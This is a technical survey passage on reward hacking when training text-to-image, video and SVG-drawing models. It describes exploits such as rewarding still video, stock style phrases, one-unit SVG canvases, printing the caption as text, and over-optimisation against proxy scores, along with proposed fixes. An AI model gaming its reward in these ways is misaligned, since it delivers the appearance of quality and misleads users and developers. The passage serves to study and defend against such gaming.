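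For SkyReels, a generator that animates a given picture, the same paper uses a second version of the bonus. This version subtracts the median speed of all the pixels, so moving the whole picture at once receives no bonus. The bonus also starts to fall above a certain speed and reaches zero for very fast motion. The sliding photograph and violent shaking would therefore receive no bonus. Moderate shaking would still receive it, as would a cut-out trilobite gliding stiffly across a motionless sea floor.

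Even this version did not reliably increase motion, and as with the composite on CogVideoX, the reward alone was not enough to predict the outcome. With the paper's own training method, the dynamic degree of SkyReels rose from 64.63 to 72.36, but with two other methods and the same rewards, it fell to 47.56 and 51.22. The starting value is for SkyReels without classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes the output follow its instructions more closely. With guidance, SkyReels scored only 47.97 before training, so the two lower results are not unusually still.

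Changing the smoothness formula instead of adding a bonus leads to the same problem. If the variance of the step sizes were divided by the square of their average, slowing a video down would not change its score. But a clip that shook by the same amount in every frame would get a perfect score, because its steps would all be the same size, and step size doesn't show whether the next step continues the movement or reverses it.

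Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, used a vision-language model instead of optical flow to score motion when they trained LingBot-Video, a video generator intended for robotics. The vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, rated the motion in each video from 1 to 5, and the rating was converted to a reward between 0 and 1. They chose this method to reward meaningful movement of the subject and to counteract static output. A second reward estimates how fast the action unfolds and penalises videos that look like slow motion, which would remove the advantage that the slowed clips had.

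A vision-language model is more likely than optical flow to distinguish a walking animal from a stream of bubbles, but it may be worse at detecting a partial loss of motion. Li and colleagues had one such model, Claude Opus 4.8, rate the general quality of clips from 1 to 7. Frozen clips averaged 3.71, but hold-2 clips averaged 5.38, slightly above the 5.29 for the originals. A prompt specifically about motion, like the one Ma and colleagues used, might do better. However, Ma and colleagues trained on six rewards together, so their before-and-after examples do not show what the motion rating contributed.

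Another option is to remove the advantage of stillness without rewarding motion. Li and colleagues describe DenseDPO, an earlier training method, as reducing a bias towards low motion by comparing clips whose motion is aligned. In the trilobite system, one could rank each script only against others whose videos contain about as much motion, so that a calm script would no longer win because of its stillness. Optical flow would still be a crude way to form the groups, but a prompt writer would gain less from inflating the measurement, because a higher reading would only move the script into a different group.

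### Training a judge to reject false motion

Li and colleagues tried to build a reward that favours the right motion, not just more motion. They started with a vision-language model they had already trained on human ratings of edited videos. A simple classifier using the model's internal features separated originals from frozen clips with 96.2% accuracy, but separated originals from hold-2 clips with only 52.9% accuracy, close to guessing. They concluded that the model needed more direct information about motion, so they also gave it the differences between neighbouring frames.

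They then trained it on pairs of videos. In some pairs, the worse video came from the motion ladder. In others, they gave the worse video *fabricated motion* by randomly shifting each frame of the original by up to 6 pixels and rotating it by up to 2 degrees, which made the video shake. The training also kept the new scores close to the original model's, to preserve its ability to judge general quality.

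Removing these ingredients one at a time showed what each contributed. Without the frame differences, the model preferred the original to hold-2 in only 47% of cases. Without the examples of fabricated motion, it detected hold-2 every time but preferred the original to a shaking version in only 53% of cases, as it had learned to favour motion but not which kind. Without the link to the original model, the correlation between its scores and human quality ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.40.

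The complete reward scored the original highest on every VE-Bench ladder, a capture rate (the share of cases where an altered clip wins) of 0%. With 120 ladders, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. On alterations that were not in its training data, the reward scored the original above clips slowed to a fifth of their speed in 95% of cases and above clips with a frozen middle section in 91%. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned generators on this reward, motion rose by only 1% on UniVideo's moving videos and 9% on CogVideoX.

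The composite scored an altered clip above the original on nearly every ladder, yet its correlation with human quality ratings was 0.55, almost the same as the new reward's 0.57. Agreement with people on ordinary videos therefore does not guarantee that a score will remain reliable under optimisation, because ordinary videos rarely include the cases that training leads to.

The new reward was less accurate on subtler false motion. Li and colleagues took the first frame of an edit and animated it with movement from a different video, so the motion was coherent but wrong for the scene. Human raters preferred the original in every vote. The reward scored the original higher in 77% of the 30 comparisons, so it was wrong in about seven. Its training examples of fabricated motion all shook at random, and training on them only partly helped it reject smooth motion that did not belong in the scene.

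That weakness matters for trilobites because a reconstruction has to avoid a gait that looks plausible but is wrong. On VE-Bench, a measure of how well an edited video preserved the source's motion had a correlation of 0.40 with human quality ratings. The raw amount of motion had a correlation of −0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. Matching the right motion was therefore a more useful target than the amount of motion. An edited video's source footage shows how the subject should move, but no such footage exists for a trilobite.

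A scorer could still check whether the requested action happens. For LingBot-Video, Ma and colleagues split each caption into actions with time windows, then had a vision-language model answer questions about whether each action appeared in the frames from its window. In a system with a prompt writer, these questions would have to come from the user's original request. If they came from the finished script, the prompt writer could write that the trilobite rests quietly on the sea floor, and a still video would pass.

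## What can a language model exploit when it controls only words or drawing code?

The exploits described so far change the picture directly. A language model produces only text, so the exploits available to it depend on how much of the picture that text determines.

A model that writes prompts can choose the subject, pose, framing, background and style, and for video, how much moves and how fast, but it cannot set pixels directly. Each of these choices can change a similarity score without making the picture more realistic. A model that writes drawing code sets every shape directly. It may also set the canvas size, and it can put written words in the picture.

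### The price of straying from the request

The prompt writer that Hao and colleagues trained is called Promptist. Its reward includes a relevance term,

$$f_{\text{rel}} = \min(20\,g - 5.6,\ 0),$$

where $g$ is the CLIP similarity between the generated image and the user's original request. The term is zero when $g$ is 0.28 or higher and negative below that. Using the original request, and not the rewritten prompt, is an important safeguard against replacing a hard request with an easy one. The trilobite scores have no such term.

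However, the relevance term penalises straying from the request without preventing it. Below 0.28, a drop of 0.05 in similarity lowers the reward by one point, and one extra point of aesthetic score offsets that. The published averages suggest that Promptist gave up a little similarity for a higher aesthetic score. On real users' requests, the aesthetic score rose by 0.79, while similarity fell by 0.02, which lowers the reward by about 0.4. The net gain is about 0.39, close to the 0.36 that Hao and colleagues report.

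The trade was probably good for users who wanted attractive pictures. Human raters also tended to find the new images more pleasing, so the aesthetic gain was not just an artefact of the score. But attractive pictures are not always realistic. Promptist added "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration", among other phrases, to the request "The roof is wet from the rain". Someone who wanted a believable photograph of a roof would be worse off, yet the image's CLIP similarity to the request might hardly change, because the picture still shows a wet roof.

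Hao and colleagues also noticed that very long rewrites sometimes gave pleasing but misleading pictures, especially when the request was short, such as a single label. This is probably because a one-word request leaves almost everything open, so the model can add scenery and style that raise the aesthetic score while the subject stays recognisable. The observation is the closest they come to describing reward hacking. They therefore capped each rewrite at a random length between 15 and 75 tokens, which makes elaborate additions harder but still leaves room for short style phrases such as "digital painting".

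### Convergence on stock phrases

Promptist's additions look alike from one request to the next. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way tend to settle on a few similar endings. They measured variety as the average distance between 16 rewrites of one request. When they trained Promptist on ImageReward, the preference model mentioned earlier, its variety was 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the model they started from.

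They then built a much simpler competitor that adds Promptist's most frequent endings to every request. They trained the learned methods with one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested all the methods on four others. The scores are for the usual reward, aesthetic gain plus relevance:

| Method | SD 1.5 | SSD-1B | SDXL-Turbo | SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
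| Promptist | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Fixed endings | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Yun and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Adding fixed endings worked better than Promptist on all four generators, although some of the differences are within the margins of error. Promptist beat its starting model only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the generator used in training.

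The table suggests that much of what Promptist learned was specific to one generator. It does not show that anyone fooled the scorer, since the reward is the same in every column. The fixed endings work for trains, cats and wet roofs alike, so they cannot depend on the request, and a model that relies on them has mostly learned what the scorer and the generator respond to. For a realism score based on fossil photographs, the equivalent might be a phrase like "museum specimen, grey background" at the end of every script.

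Yun and colleagues' own method tries to sample good prompts in proportion to their reward, instead of always choosing the best one. The target probability of a rewrite $y$ for a request $x$ is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ a constant. If the starting model finds two rewrites equally likely and their rewards differ by $\beta$, the better one should become about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and the other should not disappear.

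A plain version of this method also collapsed onto similar prompts. Yun and colleagues found that a growing share of the network's units became almost inactive, leaving it less able to learn new patterns. Their full method periodically resets part of the network, reuses high-scoring prompts from earlier in training, and gives feedback at each token. On image captions, it reached a reward of 0.88 and a variety of 0.32. Without reusing earlier prompts, it reached a reward of only 0.30.

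More variety makes one stock phrase less likely to dominate the outputs, but it doesn't correct errors in the score. If grey backgrounds inflate a realism score, the method should produce many differently worded requests for grey backgrounds.

Asking better questions about the picture might help more. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, used a vision-language model to grade whether the requested objects were present, in the right number and in the right relation to each other. A single CLIP similarity score can easily miss errors of this kind. But the same model also writes the prompts, so it may overlook the same errors when grading as when writing.

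### Rewriting without further training

A system can also search for high-scoring text by best-of-n selection, without changing the model's weights. An experiment with drawing code gives some indication of how this compares with training. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, to write SVG drawings from captions. The reward was the similarity between the caption and the finished picture, as measured by SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP.

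They then estimated, by extrapolation, that the model after only 30 training steps would need between one million and 100 million attempts per caption for its best drawing to match the scores of later versions. In this task, choosing the best of a few hundred attempts optimises the score far less strongly than training does, so it is both less effective and less likely to find a rare exploit.

Repeated rewriting may be more powerful than this comparison suggests, because Chen and colleagues' attempts were independent of each other. A system that gives the model its previous prompts and their scores can build on the best prompt. Exploits may also be common. If one script in ten happens to describe a resting animal, ten attempts will usually include at least one that does.

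Feedback can also be more detailed than a score. *RefineSVG* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to copy an image as SVG code. After the model's first draft, a program renders the drawing and makes a heat map of where its brightness, colours and edges differ from the target. The model then uses the map to revise its code, with no change to its weights. This suits tasks where the user wants a copy, but in the trilobite system, a heat map of the differences from the nearest fossil photograph would push each revision towards copying that photograph.

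### Shrinking the canvas

Rodriguez and colleagues report three exploits that appeared when they trained models to write drawing code. The first involved the size of the canvas. An SVG file can declare a *viewBox*, which sets the visible part of the drawing's coordinate system. Their scoring program originally rendered the picture at the resolution given by the model's viewBox and shrank the target image to match, so the model learned to declare a viewBox one unit wide and one unit high.

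At such a low resolution, most differences between two images vanish. A black-and-white chessboard and a plain grey square both shrink to the same grey pixel. The reward formula makes this worse because it subtracts each image's average brightness before comparing them. A one-pixel greyscale image equals its own average, so the subtraction always leaves zero. Every drawing then matches every target perfectly, as long as the program avoids dividing by a standard deviation of zero.

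Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the target image's size and proportions, so the model no longer controls them. A tiny viewBox now only enlarges one corner of the drawing, which usually lowers the score.

A score based on the rendered picture is unaffected by parts of the code that never appear in it. Chen and colleagues found that their trained model often drew shapes extending far beyond the viewBox, such as a whole elephant of which only part was visible. The renderer cuts off the rest. They suggest that overshooting takes less code than making every shape fit exactly. The visible pictures looked clean, but the hidden parts could be a nuisance for a designer who wants to edit the drawing, and the score cannot reflect that.

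### Code that becomes too short or too long

The second exploit came from a reward for compact code. For a drawing of $L$ tokens and a reference of $L_{\text{gt}}$ tokens, this reward was

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\ L - L_{\text{gt}}/2)}{L_{\text{gt}}}\right)^2,$$

with a minimum of −1. If the reference has 1,000 tokens, a drawing of the same length gets 0.75, one of 750 tokens gets 0.94, and one of 500 tokens gets 1. During training, the drawings became shorter and shorter until the output was unusable.

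Rodriguez and colleagues say this happens because the reward keeps rising as drawings shrink below half the reference length. In their published formula, the reward is flat there, so a drawing of 100 tokens gets the same reward as one of 500. A flat reward could still contribute to the collapse, because training compares attempts at the same target. Suppose four attempts have 300, 400, 600 and 900 tokens. Their length rewards are 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.84. The two shortest are above average, so the length reward favours both equally, and the next set of attempts will tend to be shorter. Only the image rewards oppose this, and they may be too weak if the length reward has a large weight.

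One fix that Rodriguez and colleagues tried was to give a reward of −1 to any drawing shorter than half the reference. With a 1,000-token reference, removing one token from a 500-token drawing would then change its reward from the maximum of 1 to the minimum of −1. They found it more stable to start the length reward at a weight of 0.1 and increase the weight gradually.

With that weight, cutting a drawing from the full reference length to half gains 0.025 points. The model can therefore still score higher by leaving out small details that add less than this to the image rewards, and the threshold rises with the weight. This is a fault when it removes the pupils from a small face, though removing an invisible shape is good.

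Without a length reward, a model can instead write code that is too long. Liu and colleagues report that their model tended to add redundant shapes that lengthened the code without improving the picture. They therefore added an efficiency reward to the two image rewards, which measured pixel error and DINO similarity. Code receives the full efficiency reward up to a set multiple of the reference length, after which the reward falls smoothly to zero. Shortening code that is already within that limit earns no extra reward, but this reward does not penalise code that is too short.

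*SVGen* (2025) instead rewards drawings with about as many paths (lines or outlines) as the reference, which discourages drawings that are too simple or too complicated. But a model could match the number by splitting one outline in two or hiding an extra path behind another shape, so the number of paths is only a rough guide to structure.

After these changes, Rodriguez and colleagues' training improved the drawings. For their larger model, the pixel error on difficult test images fell from 8.60 to 4.01, and the code went from about 2,800 tokens longer than the reference to about 250 longer. They also tried seven combinations of rewards on a smaller model. The pixel error began at 7.48 and ended between 4.50 and 4.90 in every case, so the choice of similarity measure made little difference.

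### Writing the request in the picture

The third exploit appeared when the model had to draw from a written description. It learned to print the description on the picture with SVG's text element. This raises CLIP similarity because CLIP's features reflect written words as well as objects. A white page with the words "a girl in a yellow bathing suit" can therefore score well against that description without showing a girl.

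Rodriguez and colleagues now remove text elements before they render a picture for scoring. They also added a large vision-language model as a second judge. Chen and colleagues are stricter and give a reward of zero to any drawing that contains a text element.

Both rules have side effects. The zero reward penalises a legitimate drawing of a stop sign if it uses the text element for the word "STOP". Removing the text means the model neither gains nor loses reward by adding it, so text could remain in the code and appear when a user opens the file, unless the same filter runs there too. Chen and colleagues avoid this mismatch by applying their ban in both training and evaluation.

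Neither filter prevents a model from drawing letters out of lines and curves, which models can learn to do. Rodriguez and colleagues' image-to-code model reproduced the shapes of font characters quite accurately, though it was given pictures of them to copy. Drawing a whole caption from memory, stroke by stroke, would take much more code and would be hard to discover by trial and error. A short word is more plausible and might be enough to raise the score.

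The additional judge could catch this, but the published results are a weak test of whether it does. On a set of photograph captions, the accuracy rating rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5, but a Qwen2.5-VL model gave these ratings, and models from the same family also supplied rewards during training. CLIP similarity rose as well, from 22.50 to 24.42, but printed text can inflate that score.

A more general defence is to check the finished picture for text, however the model produced it. Kaggle's contest *Drawing with LLMs*, in which entrants had to generate SVG code from descriptions, penalised text in the image. Its scoring code also cropped each image at random and applied JPEG compression. Cropping disrupts tricks that depend on exact position in the frame, and compression removes some of the fine patterns that can mislead a neural network. Neither would have much effect on a misleading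 background or style. The contest is only a partial guide to similarity rewards, because its main score came from answers to questions about the picture and an aesthetic rating, not from similarity to a reference image.

When the language model writes prompts, checking the finished picture is the only one of these defences available. The model can write a prompt for a poster or sign with certain words on it, and those words will then be part of the image, with no separate element to remove.

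### When similarity rewards improve the drawings

Chen and colleagues' similarity reward worked well when text was banned. They tested the model on captions that specify colours, positions or numbers of objects, and had a vision-language model grade the results from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 8.8 to 60.8, slightly above the 57.4 scored by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Colour improved most, from 7.1 to 84.3. Because SigLIP supplied the reward but did not grade the results, the improvement cannot come only from exploiting SigLIP.

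The drawings also became more elaborate during training. The model drew a motorcycle in four parts early on and in eight parts later, with more accurate positions. The total amount of code grew steadily. Longer code was a sign of redundant shapes in Liu and colleagues' system, but here much of the extra code improved the drawings, so code length alone is not enough to tell whether a model is exploiting its reward.

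Later in training, counting seems to have got worse. Every version saved from step 330 to step 480 scored at least 57 for drawing the right numbers of objects, but none saved from step 600 to step 780 scored above 55.1. Repeated tests of the same version could differ by almost two points, but this decline is larger and fairly consistent. Over the same period, the SigLIP scores continued to rise and colour did not get worse. A plausible explanation is that drawing six apples instead of five hardly changes the image's overall similarity to a caption. The rewards for tables in *Visual-ERM* had a similar weakness with exact details. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the decline, which is small compared with the total gain from the untrained model's score of 16.1.

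The choice of scoring network also affected the style. For the same captions, the model favoured plain colour names such as red and blue with a CLIP reward, and muted shades with SigLIP. When Chen and colleagues added DINO similarity to a reference image, predicted human preference stayed the same or rose slightly, but drawings of the same caption usually became more alike. Their variety fell from 0.189 to between 0.152 and 0.187, depending on the size of the DINO network. This is to be expected, because every attempt at a caption was compared with the same reference image.

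Some of the model's additions are harder to classify. It began to draw things the caption didn't mention, such as sprinkles on a cake or waves at a beach, and sometimes marked them in the code as optional. Chen and colleagues think these details make the scenes more natural and complete, which may well be true for an illustration. But a network trained on photographs and captions could also give a higher score to a drawing with waves simply because waves often appear in photographs of beaches. In a scientific reconstruction, the model could similarly add plants or animals that never lived alongside the subject.

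### How much protection does a narrow channel give?

Limiting a model to writing prompts does protect against invisible pixel changes like those Croce and colleagues used against DINO, since no one can describe such a pattern in a prompt. Even if the generator could produce a suitable image, the model would have to find by trial and error the words that led to it.

Drawing code gives less protection in principle, since a program could colour every pixel with its own small square. Length makes this difficult in practice. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and Rodriguez and colleagues limited their models to about 32,000 tokens, less than one per pixel. Code for coarser patterns would still fit within that limit.

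The protection does not extend to changes of content, which a prompt can make in many ways. GPT-2, the model behind Promptist, chooses each token from about 50,000 possibilities, so a 75-token rewrite can carry more than 1,100 bits. Choosing the best of a million candidates takes only about 20 bits. Many exploits need just a few words, such as "plain background", "close-up" or "resting motionless". These exploits are easier to learn than pixel patterns, because a language model already uses such phrases and can apply the same one to many requests.

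Changes of content are also often harder to detect. A filter can remove a text element and blurring can disrupt a pixel pattern, but a picture of a calm sea looks normal even if the user asked for a storm. Detecting the change requires comparing the picture with the original request. Promptist's relevance term makes this comparison using CLIP, so it is only as accurate as CLIP.

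## Do training limits or additional scores prevent the problem?

A prompt writer can carry out many of its exploits with only a few words, so restricting it to words is a weak defence. Developers can also limit how far training moves the model from its starting point, hoping to keep the early gains and stop before the exploits appear. Or they can add a second score that penalises what the first one wrongly rewards.

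### Measuring optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring outputs. The usual measure of it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the optimised model writes the text $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the same probability for the original. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the new one often writes what the old one rarely wrote. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

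For best-of-n selection, the divergence depends only on the number of attempts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To see why, let $u$ be the share of the original model's texts that a given text outscores. If there are no ties, a single attempt is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ attempts has the density $nu^{n-1}$. This density is the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, and averaging its logarithm over the selected texts gives the formula. Choosing the best of 10 gives 1.4 nats, the best of 100 about 3.6, and the best of 60,000 about 10.

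Divergence measures how selective a procedure is, but not whether it selects for the right thing. The formula is the same whether the judge scores realism perfectly or gives higher scores to calm water.

### How true quality rises and falls

Tracking how true quality changes as optimisation pressure grows requires measuring it at every stage, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a large "gold" reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of written answers, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

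The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects the initial gain, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If quality peaked at the best of 19 attempts (a divergence of 2 nats), the whole gain would be lost at the best of about 8,100 (8 nats). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

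Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n selection to improve the answers, and also far more to make them worse. A divergence limit that suits one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

Training without a separate reward model does not prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the second formula to such methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length, which such training often exploits, did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

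How far one can safely go depends on how much the judge has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ human comparisons are available and the divergence may not exceed $K$, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

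where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot bring more true quality and risks exploiting the judge's errors. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by a factor of about 1.4. In experiments over this range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, peak quality followed the predicted square root of the logarithm closely.

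This result doesn't show how far to optimise the trilobite scores, because nobody trained those scores on comparisons. A learned scoring model makes fewer mistakes when trained on more examples, but the smoothness formula is fixed and favours still video however many videos it scores. There may also be no early phase in which optimisation only improves the video. If the first calm script that wins removes some flicker and some walking together, stopping early only means that less of each is removed.

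### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that even a very strict limit on divergence can fail. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error. The limit can fail when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with arbitrarily small divergence and no improvement in true quality.

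Suppose the chance of a scoring error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$. The original model then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A model that produces one in every 100 outputs raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If the errors are above one million, producing one in every 100,000 outputs raises the average by at least as much, at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The divergence is tiny because nearly all the outputs are the same as before, and the entire gain comes from scoring errors.

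Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for text and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence.

Light-tailed errors alone do not make a score safe, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that strong optimisation brings high true quality if the errors are light-tailed *and* independent of quality. They suspect that the errors are not independent in practice, and that this explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline.

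The trilobite scores cannot exceed zero, so one bizarre video cannot earn an enormous reward. But still videos gain points, which shows that the scores' errors depend on quality, and the upper limit doesn't change that.

### Drift penalties, early stopping and ranking

The standard way to limit divergence is to subtract it from the reward. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

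where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. (This $\beta$ is a setting chosen by the developer, unrelated to the constant in the curves above.)

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, so the penalty did not steer training away from exploits and towards real improvements. They caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

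Early stopping requires knowing when to stop, and the proxy score can't be used to decide this because it keeps rising after output quality peaks. A developer could have people rate samples from several stages of training and keep the stage with the best ratings. This is sound practice, but it relies on human ratings to find the stopping point.

Ranking is no better as a general defence, because true quality still fell under best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores. Ranking can help with a narrower problem, where training methods magnify tiny score differences. *NORMGUARD* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites Pref-GRPO, which tries to avoid this by comparing images in pairs instead of maximising their individual scores.

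### Why a limit on prompts is a poor limit on pictures

Suppose the original prompt writer ends one script in fifty with "the trilobite rests motionless", and this phrase reliably gives a still video. A model that ends every script this way, and otherwise behaves as before, has a divergence from the original of $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ nats, about the same as choosing the best of 135 scripts. If only half of its scripts end with the phrase, the divergence is 1.3 nats.

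Harmless changes can increase the KL divergence far more than harmful ones. Suppose a script has 30 places where the original model was equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and the new model always uses the first. Each place adds $\log 2$, for a total of about 21 nats, although the videos may look the same. A limit loose enough to permit this rewording also permits a motionless trilobite in every video.

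In a sense, the limit also covers the videos, because the generator is fixed and the distribution of its videos therefore cannot diverge by more nats than the distribution of scripts. But 3.9 nats is enough to make an outcome that occurs 2% of the time occur every time, whether that outcome is a still image or an unusually good walk.

A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ also fails to distinguish reward hacking from real improvement. If a phrase raises the reward by $g$ without improving the drawing, the best model under the penalty multiplies the odds of using it by $e^{g/\beta}$. With $g = 4\beta$, the phrase's share of scripts rises from 2% to about 53%, and with $g = 8\beta$ to about 98%. A phrase that earned the same reward through better anatomy would become just as common, and a larger $\beta$ would limit both.

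Measuring drift in the pictures would at least avoid penalising the model for using synonyms, so the limit could be tighter. Image generation offers a close analogy. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that raises a score by adjusting the random noise from which the generator starts, without changing the generator itself. An earlier version of the method, DNO, tried to prevent reward hacking by keeping the noise close to ordinary noise. *MIRA* shows that this isn't enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. DNO produced an image with a high aesthetic score but no fly when the prompt asked for a fly. When rewarded for darkness, it made pictures almost entirely black and lost the white cat in the prompt.

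MIRA instead penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of *images* has moved from what the unadjusted noise would produce. Its average rewards were lower than DNO's, but people preferred its images in about 80% of direct comparisons. Lower rewards would be expected if part of DNO's score came from exploits. For a prompt writer, an equivalent penalty would compare new videos with those from the original scripts. It would work best against outcomes that were originally very rare, and less well against still videos if these were already fairly common.

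### Limits inside the image generator

Penalties on drift are also common when the generator itself is trained. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that the training method Flow-GRPO uses a divergence penalty to discourage reward hacking. Pan and colleagues object that such penalties treat all drift as one quantity and so restrict useful changes along with harmful ones.

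They looked for a more specific sign of trouble in generators that turn noise into a picture by a series of small movements. At each step, a network computes a velocity, which sets the movement's direction and size. Three training methods all made the velocities in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 5% to 15% larger than in the original. They calculated that increasing every velocity by 10% gives the result about 20% more energy, which shows up as strong contrast, oversharpened edges and odd white balance.

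Shrinking the velocities back to their original size after training did not repair the pictures, because the rest of the network had adapted to the larger ones. Pan and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training,

$$\lambda \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\lVert v_\theta\rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\right\},$$

where $v_\theta$ is the current velocity and $v_{\text{ref}}$ the original one. The penalty is zero unless the velocity has grown, so the network can still change direction freely. Two vision-language models judged the resulting pictures to be better, and most of the reward gain remained. Pan and colleagues report that early stopping does not account for the improvement.

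The velocity penalty worked with little loss of reward because the larger velocities did little to raise it. Over 6,400 samples, scaling all velocities up or down had an estimated average effect on the reward of close to zero. In the trilobite system, by contrast, stillness directly raises the smoothness score, so any limit on stillness would lower that score. The velocity penalty would not help there either, because training a prompt writer does not change the generator's velocities.

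### Training on several scores

A second score might reveal a flaw in the first. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator for 400 steps on CLIP similarity alone. CLIP similarity rose by 7.3% and another measure of fit to the prompt rose by 6.2%, but two measures of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

Adding more scores does not solve this on its own, they argue, because the highest achievable score differs between prompts. A picture of a trilobite half buried in sand can't match a fossil photograph as well as a picture of one in full view. If training aims for the same total on both, it keeps pushing for a higher score on the buried one after the picture is as good as it can be, and the only ways left to gain points are shortcuts that don't improve the picture. Reweighting the scores does not fix this.

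Their alternative sets a separate target for each prompt. The generator makes a batch of images for the prompt, and the method keeps each image unless another in the batch is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The kept images form the *Pareto front*, and training moves the other images' scores towards it. The first targets are achievable because they come from images the original generator made. However, a flawed image can still be on the front. A frozen video of a trilobite with a perfect smoothness score, for example, would stay there unless another video equalled that score and had better realism.

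Ba and colleagues also propose a stricter test than average scores: the share of images that improve on *every* score. Their method achieved this for 48% of images with two scores and 17% with four. These figures are higher than the 25% and 6% expected if each score independently had a 50% chance of improving, but most images still failed to improve on at least one of the four scores.

### Adding a judge of visual defects

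Hong and colleagues tested single and combined rewards on the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images. They used three main rewards. HPS predicts which images people prefer, GDino uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are present, and ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image fits the prompt. Training ran for about 3,000 steps.

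The smaller model mostly improved on the kind of score it was trained on. Training on HPS raised its preference and aesthetic scores, but its images matched the requested objects and layout less well. Training on GDino or ORM had the opposite effect. HPS training produced garish colours and began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps, while GDino and ORM training tended to produce simple scenes with one central object. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, moderate gains, but the colours remained too strong.

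Under every reward, the images had structural defects such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the scores could detect such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair containing a clean and a defective image for the same prompt. When calculating each score's accuracy, they counted a tie as half a correct answer.

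| Score | Prefers clean image | Tie | Prefers defective image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS and GDino have similar accuracies, but HPS is close to guessing, while GDino usually gives both images the same score. When GDino's scores differ, they are right in 46 of 59 cases. The aesthetic score is higher for the defective image more often than chance would explain.

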